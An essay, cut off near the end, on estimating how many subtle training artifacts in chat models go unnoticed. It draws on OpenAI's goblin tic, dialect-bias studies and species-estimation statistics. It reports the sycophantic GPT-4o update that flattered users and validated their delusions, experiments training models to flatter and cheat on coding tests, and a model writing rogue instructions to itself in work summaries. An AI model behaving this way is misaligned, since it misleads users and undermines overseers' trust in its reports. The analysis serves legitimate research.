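# Estimating how many subtle training artifacts go unnoticed in AI models

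## The goblin episode and the question it raises

A training artifact is a behaviour that an AI model learns in training without anyone intending it. Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have many, including stock phrases, needless praise for the user's question, and overuse of certain words. Some artifacts are conspicuous, meaning that an ordinary user can recognise them as odd from one or a few responses. Others are subtle, and can be noticed only across many responses or only by someone who looks for them.

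In one of the best-documented cases of a conspicuous training artifact, successive OpenAI models between late 2025 and the spring of 2026 mentioned goblins, gremlins and other small creatures in answers about ovens, legal matters and computer code. OpenAI found the cause and published an account of it. Users noticed this habit because it was so strange, but the same kind of training presumably left more ordinary habits too. It is much harder to find out how many of those exist, and how often they appear, than to find out where the goblins came from.

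### How training produces habits

A chat model starts out as a neural network that a developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This stage, called pretraining, does not produce an assistant. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a set of teaching pages, compares how a model at this stage and its finished counterpart respond to the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work. The unfinished model just continues the text.

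Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. At OpenAI, these come from humans or existing models, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the developer scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is the reward signal. In practice there are several, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Some come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Aalto University's course notes on language models warn that the answers people prefer are not necessarily the correct ones.

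This procedure doesn't separate the traits the developer wanted from those that happen to accompany them. A reward signal typically scores a response as a whole. If playful answers score well and contain creature metaphors slightly more often than dull ones do, each adjustment makes both the playfulness and the metaphors more likely, and a slight tendency can grow into a habit over a long run of training. Imitation has the same weakness, since a model copies the incidental features of its examples along with the useful ones. Developers also reuse responses from reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning, so a habit from one round can carry over to the next.

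### How the goblins came to light

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the problem to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, so OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI judged that this "did not look especially alarming" and did not pursue it further for some months.

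The discovery was largely luck. The check included these words because one person had happened to come across them. Developers usually learn that something has gone wrong when a test score drops or a training metric jumps, and neither had happened. Even the measurement did not settle whether there was a problem. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times the old rate, which could be a move from four responses in a million to eleven, or from four in a thousand to eleven. OpenAI reported the rises only as proportions.

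The habit became hard to overlook with GPT-5.4. In March 2026, users discussed it in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a thread on the forum Hacker News. One user, pants2, reported seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation, including three times within four messages in a recent one ("hiding exclusions like little goblins"). Another saw "goblin" or "gremlin" about once an hour. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected more examples, including "ovens are filthy little goblins".

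This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions of goblins came from. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each set by a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt was an instruction to act as an enthusiastic, playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. The average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many of these mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

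The other personalities differed a good deal among themselves. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's chart:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

The Default row shows a rise of 64%, well under the 175% that had alarmed nobody in November, though the two start from different baselines. If ChatGPT had offered only the Default personality, quite possibly nobody would have opened a second investigation. The habit was so conspicuous because it was concentrated in a small part of the service, where goblins were about 27 times as common as in ChatGPT as a whole.

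An audit of the training process then tied the goblins to a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins at once, and the company added an instruction to leave out goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Wired reported on the instruction on 28 April 2026, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

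By this stage the investigators knew what sort of artifact to look for. They found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and further searching turned up similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing these other tics before the search.

The search also produced a false lead. "Frog" looked like another member of the family, but most of its uses turned out to be legitimate: people do ask about frogs. So a count of words overstates the artifact by however many appearances the context called for. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of evidence on such habits, propose measuring two things separately. For a pattern *p* in a sample of *N* responses,

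*I* = (responses in which *p* occurs) / *N*

*U* = (responses in which at least one occurrence of *p* is unnecessary or inappropriate) / *N*

*U* would be a small fraction of *I* for "frog", but nearly equal to *I* for "ogre" in answers about spreadsheets. A text search is enough to find *I*, but somebody has to read and judge the responses to find *U*. That takes far more work, which is one reason few people do it for a habit nobody has complained about.

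### From one noun to the habits nobody searches for

Within about a week of OpenAI's account, readers were concluding from it that habits learned in one setting probably leak into others unnoticed much more often than they are noticed. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also turned up without it. People noticed this leak because it involved a single noun, which is easy to spot and can be counted with a text search. Training does not favor habits that fit into one word, so most leaks will be harder to see. They will be shifts in how often a model calls a tool, how it formats an answer, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, or how it interprets an ambiguous request.

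There is good evidence that habits trained under one prompt leak into others. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training and found that, as they increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it. (The increases were far less even in the released models, as the table shows, so the size of the leak depends on whether it is measured during training or after release.) An experiment with small open models also supports the claim. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to put the word "Goblin" into every answer under one fixed system prompt, then checked how often the word appeared under other prompts. They repeated this for flattery, cheating on coding tests and shortened reasoning. With 15 training prompts and two models for each of the four behaviours, they produced 120 trained models.

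Zhao and colleagues measure narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. A goblin habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread broadly, but when it was learned under some other prompts, it appeared mostly under the training prompt. The further a training prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the narrower the habit tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Earlier fine-tuning without any system prompt made later habits spread more widely in every pairing they tried, and commercial models go through many stages of training.

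So leakage is common but not universal, and how common depends on the details of a developer's process. Zhao and colleagues trained the habits in on purpose, so their results are evidence of how far a habit spreads once it exists. The experiment can't answer the larger question because it doesn't measure how often ordinary training creates a habit by accident.

The other half of the argument, that people notice what is noticeable, is close to a truism, but a comment in the Hacker News thread illustrates it. The commenter recalled that ChatGPT used to overuse "verdant", and added that this word is less noticeable than "goblin". If this one person's memory is right, even an artifact that consists of a single searchable word can attract little attention if the word is ordinary enough.

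However, developers may be able to detect artifacts that users miss, and the reverse. A shift in formatting or tool use would escape most users, but a developer who logs those things could see it on a chart. The goblins, by contrast, got past OpenAI's metrics because nobody was tracking which nouns the model used. The noticed cases are probably a skewed sample, but the argument includes no estimate of how many artifacts lie outside it and no method for getting one, so "much more common" could mean three times as common or ten thousand times.

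### Number, frequency and harm

The question of how much goes unnoticed contains three unknowns, and it is easy to slide from one to another. There is the number of kinds, where a kind is one distinct artifact, counted once however often it appears. Each kind has a frequency, the share of responses or conversations in which it appears. And each does some amount of harm when it appears, which may be none. If a model has *K* kinds, and kind *i* appears in a share *f*ᵢ of responses and does harm *h*ᵢ each time, then the expected harm per response, supposing that harms simply add up, is

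*f*₁*h*₁ + *f*₂*h*₂ + … + *f*ₖ*h*ₖ

A model with a thousand trivial quirks can do better on this sum than a model with one rare, dangerous quirk. Even a rare artifact can appear often. In a service that gives a billion responses a day, an artifact that occurs in one of every million responses appears a thousand times daily.

A list of noticed artifacts doesn't show how many kinds exist. A list of ten could come from a model with twenty artifacts if people catch half of them, or from a model with a thousand if people catch one in a hundred. The length of the list also depends on who decides what to include. *Be Transparent Only If Asked* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unwanted behaviour in one day that September, under a new policy of publishing such cases sooner, whether or not the company has explained them. In one case, an unreleased model had on 27 occasions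 during training written what amounted to rogue instructions to itself into summaries of its own work. The disclosure added six cases to the public list without any change in the models. The total also depends on how researchers define a kind, since goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons could count as six kinds or as one habit of using creature metaphors.

These reports are also a poor guide to frequency. The user who started the Hacker News thread estimated from personal experience that goblins appeared in over half of ChatGPT's conversations, and invited others to search their own histories. People who found nothing had little reason to reply. Wu and colleagues make the general point that such reports have no denominator, so they can suggest what to test but cannot establish how common something is, and that several replies in one thread are not independent observations.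 A figure that is accurate for one group of users can also be badly wrong for another, as the gap between Nerdy and the rest of ChatGPT shows.

An artifact's oddness is a poor guide to its harm. The goblins were irritating at worst. A year earlier, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The RLHF Book lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* reproduces a reply in which the model called a user's claim to be God "incredibly powerful". Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

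That was an extreme case, and people noticed within days. Milder cases may not be noticed so quickly. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cheng and others that compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. In experiments with 2,405 participants, such approval left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they preferred the approving assistants and trusted them more. The goblin investigation began with user complaints, and few users will complain about a habit they enjoy.

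## Why some learned habits are noticed and others are not

Users report an artifact only if it appears in a response, somebody recognises it as odd, and that person takes the trouble to tell someone. Suppose it appears in a share *f* of responses, a user who sees it recognises it as odd with chance *s*, and a user who recognises it reports it with chance *r*. Each response then leads to a report with probability *fsr*, and *n* responses lead to at least one report with probability

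1 − (1 − *fsr*)ⁿ

When *fsr* is small, the chance of at least one report depends almost entirely on *nfsr*, the expected number of reports. The chance is about 63% if that number is 1 and about 95% if it is 3.

Because the factors multiply, a very low value for one can outweigh high values for the rest. As an invented example, suppose a strange word appears in one of every 10,000 responses, half the people who see it find it odd, and one in 1,000 of those people reports it. A service that gives a billion responses a day can then expect 50 reports a day. A slight lean towards cautious advice might affect one response in 100, making it a hundred times as common. But if only one reader in ten million recognises it, and the same share of those readers report it, the service can expect one report every three years or slightly less.

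The formula treats each response as a separate draw, but one person usually sees many responses from the same model, and repetition makes an artifact easier to recognize. The user who saw three goblins in four messages had more reason to suspect an artifact than three users who saw one each. People therefore tend to notice an artifact sooner if it is concentrated in one feature or one group of users than if it is equally frequent but spread evenly.

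Recognition depends mostly on how rare the feature is in ordinary writing and on whether the reader has anything to compare the response with. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job sees one answer, not what it told other people or what last month's version would have said. Expertise matters too. A lawyer may notice a habit of overstating the strength of legal claims, while a client would take the same answer as good news. Publicity can raise *s* for many readers at once. For example, people who have read that chatbots overuse "delve" start to notice the word.

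Whether people report an artifact depends on how annoying it is, how easy it is to complain, and what the complaint can convey. A thumbs-down button records that someone disliked a response, but not why.

### What the GPT-4o tests missed

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update got through testing partly because the users who tried it liked it. The company had looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use. These measures can't easily distinguish a better answer from a more flattering one, so when a user gives flattery a thumbs-up, the artifact counts as an improvement.

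OpenAI trained and tested the model partly on the same kind of evidence. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A test that uses the same kind of evidence as training tends to miss whatever artifact the training signal encourages, and a bigger trial wouldn't help.

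The expert testers who found the model slightly off relied on their own judgement. But nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The release then raised *n* from the scale of a small trial to that of ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so users had no particular reason to look for one. They still complained about the model's tone, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage.

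Users most easily noticed the extreme cases of the behaviour. Praise for a user's claim to be God is odd even without another reply to compare it with, but a reply that takes the user's side slightly too readily looks like ordinary agreement.

### Conspicuous is not the same as detectable

A statistician with thousands of responses faces a different problem from a user with one. Suppose a feature appears in a share *p*₁ of one model's responses and *p*₂ of another's. To detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success (the test's "power"), the statistician needs about this many responses from each model:

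*m* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. Two invented changes illustrate the formula. In the first, the old model advises people to accept a job offer 50% of the time and the new model 51% of the time. Detecting this change takes about 39,000 responses from each model. In the second, an odd word goes from 1 response in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000. The starting rate is made up, but the proportional increase matches the first rise in "goblin". Detecting this change takes about 96,000 responses from each model. The word would appear in about 10 of the old model's responses and 26 of the new model's.

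By this measure the word is harder to detect than the tilt in advice. But users can notice the word far more easily, because "goblin" stands out in a single answer about an oven. No single response reveals the tilt, since the old model already recommended accepting half the time. The tilt could well matter more, though, because in a million conversations about job offers it would change the advice in about 10,000, and each of those answers would look normal.

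A sample of 39,000 is small for a company that handles a billion responses a day. Thinking to measure advice about job offers is harder. A developer can automatically count every word in the dictionary, but there is no equivalent list of all the ways advice can lean, although AI judges can now check responses for some patterns that users miss. Testing many features also requires larger samples. A developer who tests 10,000 features and wants only a 5% chance of any false alarm needs a much stricter threshold for each. The two samples then grow nearly fourfold, to about 146,000 and 358,000. Detecting a tilt half as large, at half a percentage point, would again quadruple the sample needed.

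### Odd words and ordinary words in scientific abstracts

Scientific papers provide an example of both sorts of change, because many researchers now draft or polish their writing with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) counted the words in 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. It projected each word's 2024 frequency from the 2021 and 2022 figures, then calculated both the ratio of the actual frequency to the projected one and the difference between them to measure the excess.

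The two measures are highest for different words. "Delves" had a ratio of 28, "underscores" 13.8 and "showcasing" 10.7. The largest gaps were for ordinary words that readers would hardly notice, such as "potential" (5.2 percentage points), "findings" (4.1) and "crucial" (3.7).

The ratio is closely related to how conspicuous a word is. At a ratio of 28, only one in 28 of the abstracts with "delves" would have been expected to contain it, so a single "delves" is a strong hint that a chatbot was involved. The gap better indicates how much text the habit has reached. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), a follow-up on open-access papers, found that "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33%. That gap of 17 points is more than three times the 2024 gap for "potential". But about two-thirds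 of the abstracts with "these" would have contained it anyway, and a reader can't tell which ones.

Common words, taken as a group, were about as informative about LLM use as rare ones. Kobak and colleagues grouped 291 of the rarer excess words and found that the share of 2024 abstracts containing at least one of them was 13.6 percentage points above the projection. For a separate group of ten common words, including "across", "within" and "particularly", the gap was 13.4 points. The researchers took the average, 13.5%, as a minimum for the share of abstracts that an LLM had processed.

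They found 379 style words with excess use in 2024, including all of the handful that earlier researchers had singled out, such as "intricate", "meticulously", "pivotal", "showcasing" and "realm". The ratio of the two counts, one or two in a hundred, is not a sound estimate of the share of artifacts people notice. The earlier researchers picked out striking examples and weren't trying to list everything, the 379 include grammatical forms of the same word, and many of the words may belong to one general habit of inflated prose. Published abstracts are also an indirect record of what chatbots write, since authors delete some of it and may have picked up some of the vocabulary themselves.

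### Differences that no single response contains

Even a careful reader of a single response can miss some artifacts, because they are differences in how a model treats two people. The best-known example is prejudice against dialects. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and standard American English, some of them in pairs with the same meaning. Without mentioning race, the researchers measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

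The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that a series of surveys had recorded since 1933. The same models produced much more favourable descriptions when the prompt named African Americans, so a tester who asked GPT-4 directly about Black people would have found nothing wrong.

The prejudice also affected decisions. In mock trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% of the time if it was in standard English. A defendant, who sees only one verdict, could not detect that difference, and an auditor comparing two separate groups of defendants would need about 800 verdicts for each dialect, by the sample-size formula.

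Researchers have since found dialect prejudice in newer models too. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini on seven German dialects, and all ten associated dialect writers with negative traits. Unlike the older models, these showed more bias when told that someone writes in dialect than when shown a sample of the dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for African American English with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. It also found more bias when a model rated both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately.

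The results may conflict because Hofmann and colleagues' explicit prompts named a race, while the later ones named a way of speaking. Developers have worked hard on how models talk about race and probably much less on how they talk about dialects. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

A sensitive test can also flag differences that aren't artifacts. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten open models to judge people as tenants, neighbours and roommates from 260 statements, each written in four varieties of English. African American English made negative adjectives more likely, by only 0.18 standard deviations on average. The shifts were only modestly larger than those from a trivial change, such as saying that a person likes red instead of blue. In judgements of roommates, "dirty" and "clean" both became more likely,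 which isn't what a simple stereotype would produce. Almost any change to a prompt shifts a model's probabilities a little, so an auditor needs a comparison like red versus blue before counting a small difference as an artifact.

### How many kinds stay hidden

Given a few assumptions, the number of hidden kinds of habit can be estimated from the number of noticed kinds. Suppose the number of kinds in a model follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with mean *L*, and people notice each kind with probability *c*. Then the numbers of noticed and hidden kinds also follow Poisson distributions, with means *cL* and (1 − *c*)*L* respectively. For a given *L*, the two numbers are independent.

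Nobody knows *L*, so the calculation starts from a range of plausible values, in the form of a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b*. Its density is proportional to *L*ᵃ⁻¹*e*⁻ᵇᴸ and its mean is *a*/*b*. The probability of noticing exactly *k* kinds is proportional to *L*ᵏ*e*⁻ᶜᴸ. Bayes' rule says to multiply the two, which gives *L*ᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹*e*⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ᴸ. This is another gamma distribution, with shape *a* + *k*, rate *b* + *c* and mean (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *c*). Multiplying that mean by the share of kinds that go unnoticed gives

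expected hidden kinds = (1 − *c*)(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *c*)

The table shows the result when people have noticed three kinds and *a* = 1. One column starts from an expectation of 10 kinds and the other from 100. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance of noticing each kind, *c* | Hidden kinds if *b* = 0.1 (10 expected at the start) | Hidden kinds if *b* = 0.01 (100 expected at the start) |
|---|---|---|
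| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 36 | 198 |

The starting assumption hardly matters if people notice half of all kinds, but it matters more than anything else if they notice one in a hundred, because three sightings then provide very little evidence about how many kinds remain unnoticed. Even the middle figure of 18 has a standard deviation of about 10.

We can't tell which row is right from the noticed count alone. If a model has 6 kinds on average and each has a 50% chance of being noticed, people will notice three on average. The same is true of a model with 300 kinds on average and a 1% chance for each, and the spread around three is exactly the same. Estimating *c* therefore requires other evidence, such as how often people notice the same kinds again.

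Estimating the average chance of noticing a kind of habit from only the kinds people have noticed gives a figure that is much too high. Suppose a model has 100 kinds. Ten are conspicuous and each has a 90% chance of being noticed, while the other 90 are subtle and each has a 1% chance. The average chance is about 10%. People notice about ten kinds, nine of them conspicuous, and the average chance among those ten is 82%. Someone who used 82% as *c* would conclude that about two kinds remained hidden, when the real number is about 90.

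### What repair leaves behind

Developers remove the artifacts that people complain about, which makes the remaining ones less and less like the ones people have seen. Suppose the developer of this imaginary model removes every kind that anyone notices. The first round takes out nine conspicuous kinds and about one subtle kind, leaving 90, of which 89 are subtle. In the next round people notice about two kinds instead of ten. Complaints have fallen by four-fifths, and the number of artifacts by only a tenth. (In practice, further training would also add new ones, some of them conspicuous.)

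Hofmann and colleagues found a pattern like this when they compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained using it. When African Americans were named explicitly, the favourability of the models' associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For speakers of African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. The two models differ in more than human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. But the researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that developers know about open racism and so filter it out of the data, train against it and test for it, while at the time they had no such measures for prejudice against dialects. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024), Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of the researchers, compared the companies' efforts to whack-a-mole and said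 "they've just gotten better at the things that they've been critiqued for".

Developers also add tests in response to complaints. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Those evaluations should help detect sycophancy in the next model, but they do little to detect habits that haven't yet caused trouble.

Users remove some learned habits from a model's text themselves. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked words in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had pointed them out as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which Geng and Trotta had pointed out at about the same time, kept rising. They attribute the difference to authors avoiding the well-known signs but not suspecting a common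 word. Another group attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta object that it started too early for that. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports a similar difference in podcasts, where "delve" rose after ChatGPT's release and then fell back, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high.

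Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had older and newer models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate", but most of the models still used "the" and "of" less than human authors do. Both of these words have also become rarer in real abstracts, a shift that has attracted little attention. The experiment doesn't show why the newer models stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Their developers may have responded to mockery of the words, or an unrelated change in training may have caused it.

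How much a repair distorts an estimate of unnoticed habits depends on whether it removes the symptom or the cause. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" while revising abstracts, it used them less but didn't stop entirely. Such an instruction shouldn't change the model's other habits, and neither should OpenAI's instruction to leave out goblins. Removing the reward signal behind the goblins addressed the cause, and may also have weakened other habits that the signal encouraged. Complaints can't show whether it did, because nobody had complained about those habits.

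## Estimating the number of unseen kinds from repeated sightings

How often people report the same kinds of artifact gives some idea of how many kinds they have missed. If 200 people each report an artifact and the reports cover only five kinds, users have probably found most of the kinds they are able to find. If the reports cover 150 kinds, there are almost certainly many more that nobody has reported.

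Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1940s, mostly for animals. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reproduces Corbet's table and gives an answer of 75 species, based on later work by I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin.

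The methods all depend on the rare species. Corbet could easily have missed a species he caught once, but he was never likely to miss one he caught 50 times, so the common species don't help estimate how many he missed. Chiu and Chao explain in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* that this is why nearly all the information about undetected species comes from the rare ones.

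For training artifacts, each report corresponds to a captured butterfly and each kind of artifact to a species. Let *n* be the number of reports, *S* the number of different kinds reported, *f*₁ the number of kinds with exactly one report and *f*₂ the number with exactly two. Suppose a developer verifies 200 reports and sorts them into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds have one report each, six have two, and the other twelve share the remaining 176.

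### The chance that the next report is new

The missing mass is the probability that the next report concerns a kind nobody has reported yet. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

In the example this is 12/200, or 6%. Suppose each report independently concerns kind *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Kind *i* is absent from all *n* reports with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds. It appears in exactly one report with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of *f*₁/*n* is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The estimate works because these two sums are nearly equal, however many kinds there are and however common each one is.

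The estimate is rough when the sample is small. Its standard error is about √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, or 2.4 percentage points in the example, so the missing mass could plausibly be between 1% and 11%. The margin of error that can be strictly guaranteed is much wider. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem by McAllester and Ortiz that limits the error to 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*), with probability at least 1 − *γ*. For 200 reports and 95% confidence, the limit is 36 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error below one point at the same confidence would take about 257,000 reports.

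Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example with even less data. They asked a language model the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once. The estimate is therefore 3/15, or 20%. One more or one fewer single sighting would change it to 27% or 13%. To make the estimate steadier, they pull it towards 50%, more strongly when single sightings make up more of the sample. This adds no information about the meanings not yet seen.

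Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using *f*₁/*n* to decide when software is ready for release. They treat each beta-test report as a draw from the population of users, so *f*₁/*n* estimates the share of users who would meet a defect that testing missed. They call it a conservative upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but a developer with a single sample can't treat it as an upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% against a true value of 27.7%, and it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

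Their reading also requires a record of every encounter with a defect, such as automatic crash data. Training artifacts cause no crash, so a list of them contains only what users chose to report. The 6% is the chance that the next *report* is about something new, which can be very different from the chance that the next response contains an unnoticed artifact. A common but hard-to-recognise habit, such as the lean towards cautious advice in the earlier example, draws so few reports that it adds almost nothing to the missing mass. A low figure would mean that users had nearly run out of new things to report, but subtle artifacts could still be widespread.

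### A lower bound on the number of kinds

A missing mass of 6% could be six kinds that each account for 1% of reports, or 6,000 kinds that each account for 0.001%. Language Log's *Why estimating vocabulary size by counting words is (nearly) impossible* makes the same point about words, explaining that the method estimates the probability of meeting a new word reasonably well, but the number of unseen words much less well.

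The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound for the number, known as Chao1:

total kinds ≥ *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The example gives 30 + 144/12 = 42, so at least 12 kinds remain unreported. (The exact version multiplies the second term by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which makes no practical difference here.)

The bound follows from a relation between the chances of zero, one and two reports. If a kind draws *λ* reports on average, these chances are exp(−*λ*), *λ* exp(−*λ*) and *λ*² exp(−*λ*)/2. The square of the chance of one report is twice the product of the other two chances. If every kind had the same *λ*, the expected number of unreported kinds would therefore be the square of the expected *f*₁ divided by twice the expected *f*₂. If the kinds differ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number can only be larger. The web page *deriving the chao1 estimator for species richness*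 gives the exact version of this argument, which works for any set of frequencies.

The inequality holds for averages, so a single sample can produce a bound that is too high. If three of the six kinds with two reports had received a third report, *f*₂ would have been 3 and the bound would have been 54.

### How far ahead the counts reach

Good and Toulmin's formula predicts how many new kinds will turn up in a further *tn* reports:

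new kinds ≈ *tf*₁ − *t*²*f*₂ + *t*³*f*₃ − *t*⁴*f*₄ + …

Corbet asked about a second trip as long as the first, so *t* was 1 and the answer was 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75. For another 100 reports in the artifact example, *t* is ½, and the first two terms give 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 new kinds. The remaining terms can change that by at most 1.5.

The most famous use of the formula concerns Shakespeare. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. From these counts, Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, concluded that he knew at least 35,000 more. Chao1 gives a lower minimum of about 23,800 more. According to Futility Closet's *What Needs More Words?* (2019), the known works total 884,647 words, and Efron and Thisted estimated that a newly discovered body of work of the same size would contain about 11,460 new ones. The missing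 mass is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%, so someone reading a lost play would meet a new word about once in every 60, even though Shakespeare had used less than half the words he knew.

The formula becomes unreliable for *t* above 1 because the powers of *t* grow, so each term changes the estimate more than the last. Efron and Thisted shrank the later terms to stabilize the sum. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that estimators of this type work for *t* up to a multiple of log *n*, and that no method works beyond that range for every possible set of frequencies.

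How far ahead a forecast can usefully extend grows only with the logarithm of the number of reports. Orlitsky and colleagues measure error on a scale where always guessing the midpoint of the possible range gives an error of at most 0.25. The simplest form of their guarantee is an error of about *n*^(−1/*t*), leaving out a constant, where *n* is the number of reports and *t* is the length of the forecast as a multiple of the sample. This beats the midpoint guess for *t* up to roughly 4 with 200 reports, and up to roughly 10 with a million.

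*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes how many kinds people will find in a given period from how many exist. Forecasting discoveries far ahead requires an assumption about how quickly kinds become rarer. A common assumption is a power law, which gives about *S*[(1 + *t*)ᵅ − 1] new kinds, where *α* is *f*₁/*S*. In the artifact example, *α* is 0.4, so another 20,000 reports (*t* = 100) would bring about 160 new kinds. This is far more than the Chao1 lower bound of 12 unseen kinds, but 200 reports are too few to show whether the power law continues that far.

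### Two auditors and the overlap between them

A related method compares separate searches. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, a column on measuring computer security, explains it with frogs. Catch *n*₁ frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go. Later, catch *n*₂ frogs and count the *m* that have marks. If marked frogs are as common in the second catch as in the whole pond, the number of frogs is

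*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Geer's example has catches of 41 and 62 frogs, with six marked frogs in the second catch, which gives an estimated population of 424. Correcting for small samples lowers the estimate to 377.

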